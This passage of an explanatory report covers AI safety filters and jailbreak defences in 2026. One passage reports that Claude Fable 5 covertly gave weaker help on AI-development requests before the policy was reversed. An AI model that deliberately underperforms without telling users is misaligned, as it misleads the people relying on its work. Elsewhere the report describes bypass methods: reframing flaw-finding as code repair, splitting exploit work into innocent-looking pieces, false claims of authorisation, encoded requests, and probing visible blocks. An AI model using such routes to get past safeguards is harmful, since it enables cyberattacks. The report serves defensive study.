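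Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the result as showing that any safety system with fewer computational resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities. That is broader than the formal theorem, which doesn't cover every filter that uses less compute than the model.

### From the worst case to deployed filters

The theorem also doesn't show that anyone can jailbreak a particular commercial model. *Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on Gluch's April 2026 MIT lecture about the theorem, states this explicitly. The modified model M′ is a new construction that looks for disguised prompts and carries them out. The theorem shows that such a model could exist, but it doesn't apply to a fixed model that its developer trained honestly.

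Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body may have to filter models whose internals it can't inspect, so its filter has to work for every possible model. That is a good argument against relying on an auditor's filter. The argument is weaker for a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which trains both the model and the filter and needs the filter to work only for that model.

A simpler version of the weakness exists in practice. Quanta Magazine reports that filters on several commercial chatbots let through encoded requests that the underlying models could decode. Yang and colleagues similarly found that LlamaGuard caught far fewer encoded prompts than plain ones.

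Persona prompts mostly work differently because they are written in ordinary language, which a small filter can read in full without solving anything first. When the filter misses one, the cause is more likely its training than its size, and the provider can improve the training. Even the tiny models in AdaptiveGuard and in the experiments by Hawkins and colleagues recognised most of the personas they were tested on. A larger filter may well do better on subtle cases, but no theorem here implies that ordinary personas must get past a small one.

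Ball and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that a filter can still fail when it reads the answer along with the prompt, even if it has more computing power than the model. But the theorem assumes a kind of harm that neither the filter nor the model can check, and that may take far longer to work out than either has time for. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain customers.

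Harm is easier to recognise in most of what providers filter. A chemist can recognise instructions for making a nerve agent without seeing anyone follow them, and a filter can learn from examples that chemists have labelled. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The bug bounties showed that "trivial" is too strong for real filters, but the theorem gives no reason to think they can't keep improving on subjects like this. The theorem may matter more for advice whose harm emerges slowly, or for code with a deliberately hidden flaw.

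Both theorems cover only external filters, not probes, which read a model's internal activity. If the model decodes a hidden request, its activity may contain some trace of the request, so a probe wouldn't need to decode the request itself. Experiments are needed to show whether a probe can be trained to detect that trace.

This also weakens Ball and colleagues' conclusion in the published version that resources for safety "must match or exceed" resources for capability. They prove that certain low-compute external filters can't give a guarantee, but not that an equally powerful filter would be enough. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that attackers might fool an equally powerful filter with text written for that purpose, and Wang and colleagues had already seen this happen to a filter based on GPT-4o.

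In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found that the rate of harmful answers fell as filters did more work, but levelled off above zero for every model they tried. This seems to confirm a general limit, yet it is weak evidence about trained classifiers because the filters relied largely on keywords and simple rules, and keywords also decided which answers counted as harmful.

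A provider also can't rely on the chat model's refusals to catch everything a filter misses. Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a similar limit for the model's own training and cited malicious personas as a practical example. If training makes a behaviour rare but not impossible, some prompt can still bring it out. But the proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a prompt easily, or that the same prompt would also get past a filter. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, a rational attacker never uses a prompt that takes more effort to find than its answer is worth.

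## June to September 2026: Claude Fable 5's filters are tightened and loosened

Outsiders usually learn little about why a provider changes a filter or how the change affects ordinary users. The best-documented exception dates from June 2026, when a report about a single technique led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model. Anthropic retrained a filter to block that technique, and by September it had loosened its filters.

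### Filters that were strict on purpose

Anthropic released Fable 5 with Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at first only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. When a filter on Fable 5 flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead.

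In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also gave the filters an unusually wide safety margin, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate probably varies widely between users, since someone who asks for recipes may never trigger a filter, while a programmer may trigger one every day.

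The margin reduces ordinary mistakes. Like any lower threshold, it also makes it harder to evade the filter by rewording a request, because an attacker has to bring the request's score down further.

After the model returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that it trains its filters to tell apart. "Dual use" refers to skills that both attackers and defenders need.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
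|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
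| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, and treat most blocks as errors |

The line between the two middle categories depends partly on other companies' models. If a competitor releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, using Fable 5 to find that kind of flaw becomes a low-risk use. A filter trained before the release will then misclassify that use, even if nobody has attacked the filter.

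The Hacker News (2026) reports that in an early test, an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. In an internal test, the filters stopped all progress on offensive tasks, although nobody tried to evade them. Fable 5 went offline three days after its launch because of a technique that was simpler than any persona.

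### The Amazon report

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon researchers' report at Anthropic's request. She explains in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues. When they asked it to repair the code instead, it did, and they turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

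If this was a jailbreak, it was a very simple instruction-style one. The researchers changed only the stated purpose of the work, from looking for weaknesses to removing them, without giving the model a character to play or telling it a story.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then spoke with White House officials, who decided to restrict the model, and President Trump approved the decision soon after. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* gives this account, citing the Wall Street Journal. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

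The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The concern is understandable, though, because the filter had refused one request and then allowed a differently worded one that revealed much the same thing. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws. Anthropic itself says the model behind the filter could cause serious damage without safeguards.

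Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. In Anthropic's view, the technique had produced routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin. Anthropic also objected that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading company could release a new model.

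The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in the report weren't dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers used known or planted flaws, which other models could also find, so the test couldn't show what would happen if someone asked Fable 5 to repair a complicated program with a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Under Anthropic's categories, finding that flaw would be a high-risk use.

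Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. In her view the requests worked because they were defensive, and defenders need a model that can repair code, explain why a repair matters and write tests for it. She concluded that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would "only weaken the model for defense". About 100 security professionals signed an open letter opposing the controls and arguing that Fable 5 was good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws.

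Anthropic gave Moussouris the report to review, and Kahn cites an Axios story in which an unnamed source suggested that choosing her may have inflamed tensions with the White House. But her argument doesn't depend on who asked for it, and Anthropic later classified fixing simple or already known flaws as benign use, which largely supports her. The exploit is harder to defend on those terms, because Anthropic classified writing exploits as high-risk dual use.

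### How serious is a jailbreak?

Another claim came shortly after the launch from Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, who said that several AI agents working together had got Fable 5 to give useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only bypassed the chat model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, and that the separate filters had kept working. Anthropic added that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

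This is plausible, because a framing can get the chat model to comply without getting anything dangerous past the filter. The answers from another model may have come from the fallback, though SecurityWeek doesn't say so. Still, the public had only Pliny's screenshots and Anthropic's judgement of them. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous content, but such a review can find only what the company's monitoring can recognise.

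Some of the trouble came from people using "jailbreak" for very different things. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into minor, narrow harmful and universal ones. By the end of June, it considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor and knew of no universal one.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale with four axes:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of an expert.
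2. Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

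The rater adds up the scores and converts the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops there and assigns level 0. The rater may raise the result, for example if the company can't fix the problem soon, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

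On this scale, the dispute over Fable 5 is mostly about capability gain. If Anthropic is right that the researchers got nothing they couldn't have gotten from other models, the technique is at level 0, however easy it is to use. If the same request would also get Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model can, the gain is above zero and the other axes matter too. The technique would then score high on discoverability, because it is a few ordinary words that newspapers have printed. It would score somewhat lower on ease, because the researchers had to build the test scripts by hand.

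A company whose model has just gone offline has an obvious interest in a scale that rates the reason as harmless. But the rule about existing tools is sensible, and outsiders can check it by giving the same task to other models. Anthropic has also promised to start on temporary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to have staff watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

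### What the 99% figure measures

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained filter. Anthropic says the new filter blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also attributes both statements to Anthropic.

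Taken at face value, this is a successful update. It addresses the first of the three complaints people make about updated filters, that the same technique still works. It's unclear whether it also addresses the second, that a reworded version works, because Anthropic doesn't say how far its test cases departed from the original wording. *Rapid Response* showed that a retrained filter can block nearly every familiar attack and still miss noticeably more of the altered ones. The figure also doesn't cover unrelated techniques.

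Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting through. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded and each was independent, somebody would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic would reply that the success would be worthless and that 68 blocked attempts in a row might attract attention.

The figure also leaves out how often the filter flags harmless requests, which matters more for this technique. A filter that blocked every request to repair code would stop the technique in 100% of cases. Anthropic admits that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no rate. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), many users complained in July that the model had become less capable, until an outside benchmark showed that the model was unchanged and that a filter was redirecting the hardest tasks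 to Opus 4.8.

The update got Fable 5 back into service, but if Anthropic's own assessment is correct, it made almost nobody safer. An attacker who wanted the blocked answers could get them from several other models, so the block would only delay the attacker by the time it takes to switch.

### Visible and hidden blocks

Fable 5 tells users when a filter has blocked a request and passed it to Opus 4.8, so honest users can rephrase the request or go elsewhere. But the notice is just as useful to someone looking for wordings that the filter misses, because each attempt shows whether the last change helped. Each result is only a yes or no, but n results can in principle distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities.

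Anthropic assumes that attackers will use this feedback. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version released in September, describes an automated test in which one model attacks another. The attacker can call the guarded model up to 400 times, is told about every block, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. It succeeds only if a separate check confirms that it has reached a concrete goal, such as encrypting the files on a test machine. Unlike the weekly retraining experiments on prompts from 2023, this tests a filter against an attacker that can adapt to being blocked.

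Hiding the block is one way to deny attackers feedback, and Anthropic tried this at launch for a different subject. When Fable 5 recognised a request about developing advanced language models, it gave less effective help without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make these safeguards visible.

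Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can cover a much narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

If people can test where a filter's boundary lies, the provider needs a safety margin, so it has to place the boundary well outside the requests it wants to stop. It can draw the boundary tightly when nobody knows that one exists. Some of the false alarms that Fable 5's users complained about therefore result from the provider being open with them about the filter.

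But hiding the block also harms people the filter never flags, because if a model sometimes gives worse answers on purpose, anyone who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether it was deliberate. A programmer who unknowingly receives weakened code may build on it for weeks, whereas a refusal would have delayed them by only a few minutes. The secrecy also wouldn't have lasted, because people can compare a model's answers with those of its competitors, and Anthropic had already described the policy in its documentation. The company concluded that users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting that kind of request altogether.

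### Loosening the biology filter

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including ones about lab results and symptoms. The company thought the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and it preferred a crude filter to delaying the release by weeks or months.

Dangerous biology research is difficult to separate from legitimate research. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Growing a dangerous pathogen may be a step towards a weapon or a live vaccine. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know this and present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

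On 7 August Anthropic announced a new filter, trained from rewritten rules by the method it had used since 2025. Staff described the permitted uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

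The 85% drop in fallbacks could in theory include some requests that the new filter should have blocked, so false positives may not have fallen by as much. Most of the requests that no longer trigger the filter were probably harmless, since the old filter blocked nearly everything in biology. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate with the announcement and no test against jailbreaks, so it is unknown how much easier the filter became to evade.

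### Loosening the cybersecurity filter

The cybersecurity filters changed on 1 September with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer. The 85% figure probably repeats the August improvement, because Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic was under commercial pressure to make these changes. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

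The 60% drop in interventions has more than one cause. Anthropic made the filter more accurate on defensive work such as patching known flaws, and it also stopped blocking some requests that it no longer considered a problem. Fable 5.1 can now look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but the filter still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with.

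The policy change undid much of the July update. In June the government restricted a model because researchers had used it to find and repair flaws in source code. In July a new filter blocked their technique almost every time. In September Anthropic allowed the task itself for everyone but still prohibited working exploits. When outside testers at Trajectory Labs later reported that they had got Fable 5.1 to identify and patch a flaw, Anthropic didn't count it as a jailbreak because its policy permits that.

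Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1, with its looser filter, as against Fable 5. Gray Swan, another outside tester, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. These results suggest that changing a filter's rules and examples can remove many false alarms without letting in many more attacks, which moving the threshold alone could not do. In another Anthropic test, Fable 5.1's filters reached the maximum score on a set of harmful examples, so that set is too easy to reveal a small loss.

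Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. Apart from the patching case, it reported ten possible successes. In all ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that looked defensive or educational. Fable 5.1 was never given the target or the overall aim, and the filter blocked requests that stated the aim. Six of the ten led to no working exploit. In the other four, the testers needed a second, less capable model for the decisive steps.

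In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues described this weakness in judging each part separately. They also noted that it mostly helps people who already know which parts to ask for, as these testers did. Anthropic expects that weaker models would have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help.

The remaining false alarms also measurably reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of 66 technical tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the 5.1-point gap is large but could still be chance. However, paddo quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards intervening on some tasks, and paddo doesn't list cybersecurity among the test's fields. Anthropic also says these safeguards were earlier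 and less precise, so the released version may lose fewer points.

A fallback can create its own problem, because the filter sends the most suspicious requests to an older model. In one of Anthropic's tests with hostile instructions hidden in material the model had to read, the system passed 64% of requests to a fallback. All the successful attacks were among those requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Selection explains some of this difference, since the filter had already removed the requests that looked worst. But paddo also quotes Anthropic's finding that the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. A provider that tightens its filter should also check how well the fallback resists jailbreaks, even though a weaker model can give less help with dangerous tasks.

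Anthropic kept strong safeguards in both fields when it released the next version on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) instead points people doing legitimate work there to two programmes that check who they are.

### Claims that a text filter can't check

Anthropic writes that, in high-risk dual-use work, a lawful test attack differs from a crime in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Neither is visible in the text. A user can claim to be a security tester whose client has agreed to the attack, and the claim looks the same whether or not it is true. A false claim of this kind is a persona attack in which the user, rather than the model, plays the role. It is more plausible than a character like DAN because many honest users really are security testers.

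Better training can't solve this. Suppose that honest and dishonest users send exactly the same text, and that a share p of them are dishonest. Whatever the filter does with the text, it does to both groups, so the share of harmful requests it catches equals the share of harmless ones it blocks. In the formula for the share of blocks that are correct, 1 − FNR then equals FPR, and the formula reduces to

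share of blocks that are correct = p

If one in 100 people who send the text is an attacker, 99 of every 100 blocks are wrong. A larger filter with more examples would do no better. A filter can improve only if it receives more than the text, such as the account's history.

Attackers have already used such claims. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool for espionage against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The operators told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company and were running defensive tests. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring use of the tool and banned the accounts.

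Newer chat models haven't clearly become more sceptical. In tests for its September release, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Reviewers also thought it slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist if the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. They didn't see this often, and the standard instructions on Anthropic's own chat service reduced it. Still, Anthropic can't rely on the model to recognise a false role that the filters miss.

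The alternative is to check identity outside the conversation. Organisations in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program get reduced safeguards for work on systems they are authorised to protect, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A similar programme covers the life sciences. At first the cyber programme was limited to less capable Claude models, but by November organisations could apply for Mythos through either programme.

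Suppose that 10,000 people ask for the same exploit. Of these, 9,000 are professionals who can prove it, 900 are honest but can't, and 100 are criminals. A text filter can stop all the criminals only by also blocking the 9,900 honest people. If the provider instead verifies the 9,000 and blocks everyone else, it still stops every criminal but wrongly blocks only 900 people, about 91% fewer. Lying about one's job in the chat then no longer has any effect.

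The 900 are the weak point of the arrangement. They might be students, volunteers who maintain free software, or professionals outside the US, since the life sciences programme was open only to US organisations when paddo described it in September. Verification also gives attackers a new reason to steal a verified employee's login, because the looser filter comes with it. The provider then has to notice from the account's behaviour that a different person is using it.

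## 2026: filters that retrain themselves within a day

Anthropic took about two months to replace the biology filter it had launched with Fable 5. Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that supplies a filter to other organisations, makes smaller changes much faster. Since April 2026 an automated system has handled most of its updates, and *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports that each one takes 16 to 24 hours. Sangfor's staff took 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand.

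The filter is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that labels a prompt, or a prompt and its answer, as harmful or harmless. In two months Sangfor identified 15 new threats that the filter handled badly, and the system fixed 14 of them. Staff had previously fixed three or four a month. The system failed twice on the remaining threat, an attack in a language with little training data, because the language models that write its training examples are weak in such languages. Staff then took over.

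### From a confirmed miss to a new filter

A round starts when staff confirm a weakness. It may be a jailbreak technique that the filter hasn't learned, or a harmful subject, such as coaching gamblers, that nobody trained it to block. The round then has six steps:

1. Staff describe the weakness and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a new technique, they work out how it changes a text and make the same changes to plain requests that staff have already labelled. A harmless request keeps its label in the new style.
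3. The system checks every label, then the batch as a whole. A technique has to appear with all ten kinds of harm that Sangfor's rules cover, and 20% to 30% of the harmless examples have to lie close to the boundary with harmful ones.
4. The current filter classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the filter finds hard and some of the easy ones.
5. The system trains a new filter on these examples and on those from all earlier rounds. It starts from the original language model each time, so a bad version leaves no trace in later ones.
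6. The system tests the new filter, then releases it, trains it further or goes back to write new examples.

Writing the examples takes about five hours, checking and selecting them three, and training six.

These hours don't include the time before anyone notices the weakness. For new subjects, Sangfor has a partly automatic way of noticing. The system compares each conversation x with the ten most similar training examples:

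s(x) = average of 1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)) over the ten nearest examples x′

Here φ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. A high score therefore means that nothing in the training data resembles the conversation. When at least 30 high-scoring conversations form a group, staff review the group. Comparing meanings matters because a new harmful subject may come in ordinary wording. Yang and colleagues' filter never learned two kinds of misinformation in Sangfor's tests because it adapts only to prompts that look unfamiliar, and these did not.

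Sangfor considers automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques too unreliable, so its staff collect new techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and forums. If people share a technique only in private, as one Discord community did for more than three months in 2023, Sangfor could miss it for as long. However, having a person confirm each weakness makes it harder for attackers to poison the training data.

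### Training on the filter's own mistakes

On an unfamiliar threat, a filter tends to make mostly one kind of mistake, either letting harmful prompts through or blocking harmless ones. The fourth step shifts the training data towards whichever mistake the current filter makes more often.

An example counts as hard if the filter gets it wrong in any of the eight tries, or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. If H is the number of hard examples with a given label, the system keeps

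H hard examples + ρ × H easy examples

where ρ is 0.5 for the label that the filter handles better and 0.25 for the other. In the round on role-play, the published totals imply that about 1,104 of the hard examples were harmless and 570 were harmful. Adding 276 easy harmless examples and 285 easy harmful ones gives the 2,235 that the system kept out of 4,000.

For role-play, this selection saved computing power, but a filter trained on all 4,000 examples did just as well. The easy examples were necessary. A filter trained only on the hard ones caught 89.37% of harmful prompts, while the other two filters caught more than 97%. The improvement probably came more from the paired harmful and harmless examples than from the method of choosing among them.

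### The test for release

The system decides what to do with a new filter from its F1 score:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful prompts the filter catches, FP the number of harmless ones it blocks and FN the number of harmful ones it misses. Sangfor multiplies the result by 100, so a perfect filter scores 100.

If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system writes new examples. If it is at least 95, and no earlier threat's score has fallen by more than 5 points, the system releases the filter. Anything in between gets about eight more hours of training. During this training, the filter answers each prompt several times and earns a reward for correct labels, with a larger penalty for a miss than for a false alarm. Role-play needed this extra training, which raised its score from 93.46 to 98.44.

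A single score is convenient for an automated system, but it can hide a lot of false alarms, so the two error rates are more informative. Sangfor's role-play test has 1,260 harmful prompts and only 643 harmless ones. A filter that blocked everything would score 79.7 on it, not far below the 84.1 that Sangfor's filter scored at the end of March. A filter that caught every harmful prompt could block about one harmless prompt in five and still score 95.

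### What the role-play round fixed

The table compares the filter Sangfor was using on 30 March with the one produced by the role-play round. The last three columns apply the measured rates to 200 harmful and 9,800 harmless role-play prompts.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Caught out of 200 | Blocked out of 9,800 | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
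| 30 March | 97.38% | 66.87% | 195 | 6,553 | 2.9% |
| After the role-play round | 97.70% | 1.71% | 195 | 168 | 54% |

The old filter already caught nearly all the attacks, but it also blocked two thirds of the harmless role-play. That presumably included prompts like one printed in the paper, in which the model plays a Roman fire chief who directs people out of a burning bathhouse. The filter had learned to treat the form of role-play as a sign of harm and gave too little weight to what the user wanted from the character. As a result, it often blocked attacks because they contained role-play, rather than because the request was harmful.

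Replaying old jailbreaks would not have revealed this problem. On the test set, the updated filter caught about four more harmful prompts and blocked about 419 fewer harmless ones. A provider that tracked only the share of attacks caught would have seen a rise from 97.38% to 97.70% and concluded that the update was hardly worth making.

The problem also differed from the one Sangfor faced with gambling, where the old filter caught only 42.58% of harmful prompts and blocked 17.79% of harmless ones because it had not been trained on the subject. After retraining, the figures were 98.88% and 1.50%. Sangfor counts both rounds of retraining as closing a new threat, although the gambling round mainly improved detection of harmful prompts and the other mainly reduced the blocking of harmless ones.

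Sangfor chose the harmless role-play prompts for the test partly because the filter had wrongly blocked them, so 66.87% is not the rate at which it blocked role-play in ordinary traffic. The paper also says the filter had let the harmful prompts through, which is hard to reconcile with the filter catching 97.38% of them. The 30 March filter was four rounds older than the one that the role-play round replaced, but this matters little because the F1 score had risen only from 84.1 to 87.3 over those four rounds.

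Because the old filter caught so many of these attacks, the test can't show whether retraining helps a filter catch new personas. A second test is more useful. It contains 529 role-play attacks from another research group, which Sangfor didn't use for training. The F1 score on them rose from 88.63 before the round to 97.97 after it. There are no harmless prompts in this set, so the score depends only on the share caught, r:

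F1 = 2r / (1 + r), and therefore r = F1 / (2 − F1)

The round improved detection of role-play from a different source, raising the share caught from about 80% to 96%. One more round of retraining, on another technique, lowered it to about 94%.

Training the filter on one technique helped much less against unrelated ones. Sangfor's sixth round covered requests written in mathematical notation. The filter's score on these rose only from 58.0 to 68.7 over the five earlier rounds, then reached 97.0 after it trained on them. A fast update shortens how long a new technique works, but someone still has to find the technique first.

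### Harmless prompts in disguise

*DARWIN* tests more directly whether a filter learns to recognize a prompt's form or its intent. Its automated attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless prompts to make the current filter misjudge them, and the filter then trains on the rewritten prompts with the correct labels. The filter can't succeed by blocking every prompt that looks disguised, because most of the disguised prompts are harmless. Each of the 20 rounds uses 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised harmless ones, and the plain versions of all 250.

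The researchers removed the harmless material in two stages and measured the false alarms.

| Training data | Everyday questions blocked | Harmless requests on sensitive subjects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.2% | 20% |
| No disguises on the harmless prompts | 18.5% | 41% |
| No harmless prompts | 41.8% | 75% |

Just removing the disguises from the harmless prompts made false alarms on everyday questions about 15 times as common. The filter still had plenty of harmless examples, but most of the elaborately worded prompts in its training data were now harmful. The two reduced versions also caught more harmful prompts than the full version, so a benchmark of only attacks would rank them higher.

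Even the full version blocks a fifth of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. That is better than the 41% blocked by the best competing filter in the comparison, but people who ask such questions for work would still be blocked often.

### Tests that stand still

Sangfor tests its filter on fixed sets of prompts. Nobody rewrites the prompts that the updated filter blocks and tries again, so the scores don't measure how long an update would hold up against an attacker who does. The filter also handles only single requests or single exchanges. Most of Sangfor's customers' traffic takes that form, but the tests don't cover a persona that someone builds up over a long conversation.

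The published scores may also be slightly too high. The role-play filter's score of 93.46, which triggered extra training, and its 98.44 afterwards seem to come from the same test set. If so, the system kept training the filter until it did well on that set. Sangfor hasn't published the filter's miss rate or false alarm rate in live use, so "closed" may mean only that the filter passed the release test for a threat.

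*CoDeL* (2026) shows that a defender improves faster against a fixed set of attacks than against an attacker who also improves. It studies agents, which are models that use tools, and instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads. When the attacker kept using the same attacks, three rounds of training reduced its success rate from 40.4% to 4.5%. When the attacker also improved after each round, a similar reduction, from 29.4% to 3.2%, took ten rounds. A defender that quickly beats an old set of attacks has mostly learned to stop those particular attacks. When only the attacker improved, its success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%.

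*DARWIN* lets both the attacker and the filter evolve. The filter trained against the evolving attacker caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average. A filter trained on a fixed set with the same number of prompts, all from the final and strongest version of the attacker, caught 89.6%, so it missed about twice as many. The evolving filter did better because each version trained on its own mistakes, as in Sangfor's system.

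The researchers then tested the filter on whole families of attack left out of training, which *Rapid Response* never did. They defined a family by how the attack works, so rewording a familiar technique didn't make it new. The share of these attacks that got past the filter fell from 54% early in training to 26% by the end. When the attacker kept its original collection of techniques throughout, 49% still got through, so most of the improvement came from the growing variety of attacks.

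This is some of the best evidence that updates can help with techniques the provider has never encountered. But 26% is still high enough that, if attempts were independent, three would have a better than even chance of getting past the filter, though not necessarily of getting a useful answer from the chat model. The researchers also wrote the unfamiliar attacks once and didn't adapt them to later versions of the filter.

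### Writing rules after each failure

Even with a 16-hour update, a known technique still works for most of a day. The system in *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by adding safety rules to the chat model's own instructions instead of retraining anything. Although it isn't an external classifier, it also has to learn something general from one failure.

After each conversation, a judge checks the whole record for anything harmful the model did. If it finds a failure, a language model turns it into a rule about when to be careful, what to look for and how to respond. The system groups related rules under more general ones. For the next request, it selects at most three relevant rules and adds them to the instructions, along with the general rules above them. A successful attack can therefore improve the defence before the next request.

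The team tested this with two existing automated attackers that revise their prompts after each refusal. The table shows how often each succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model.

| Defence | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, a fixed filter | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| Rules learned from failures | 17.8% | 7.8% |

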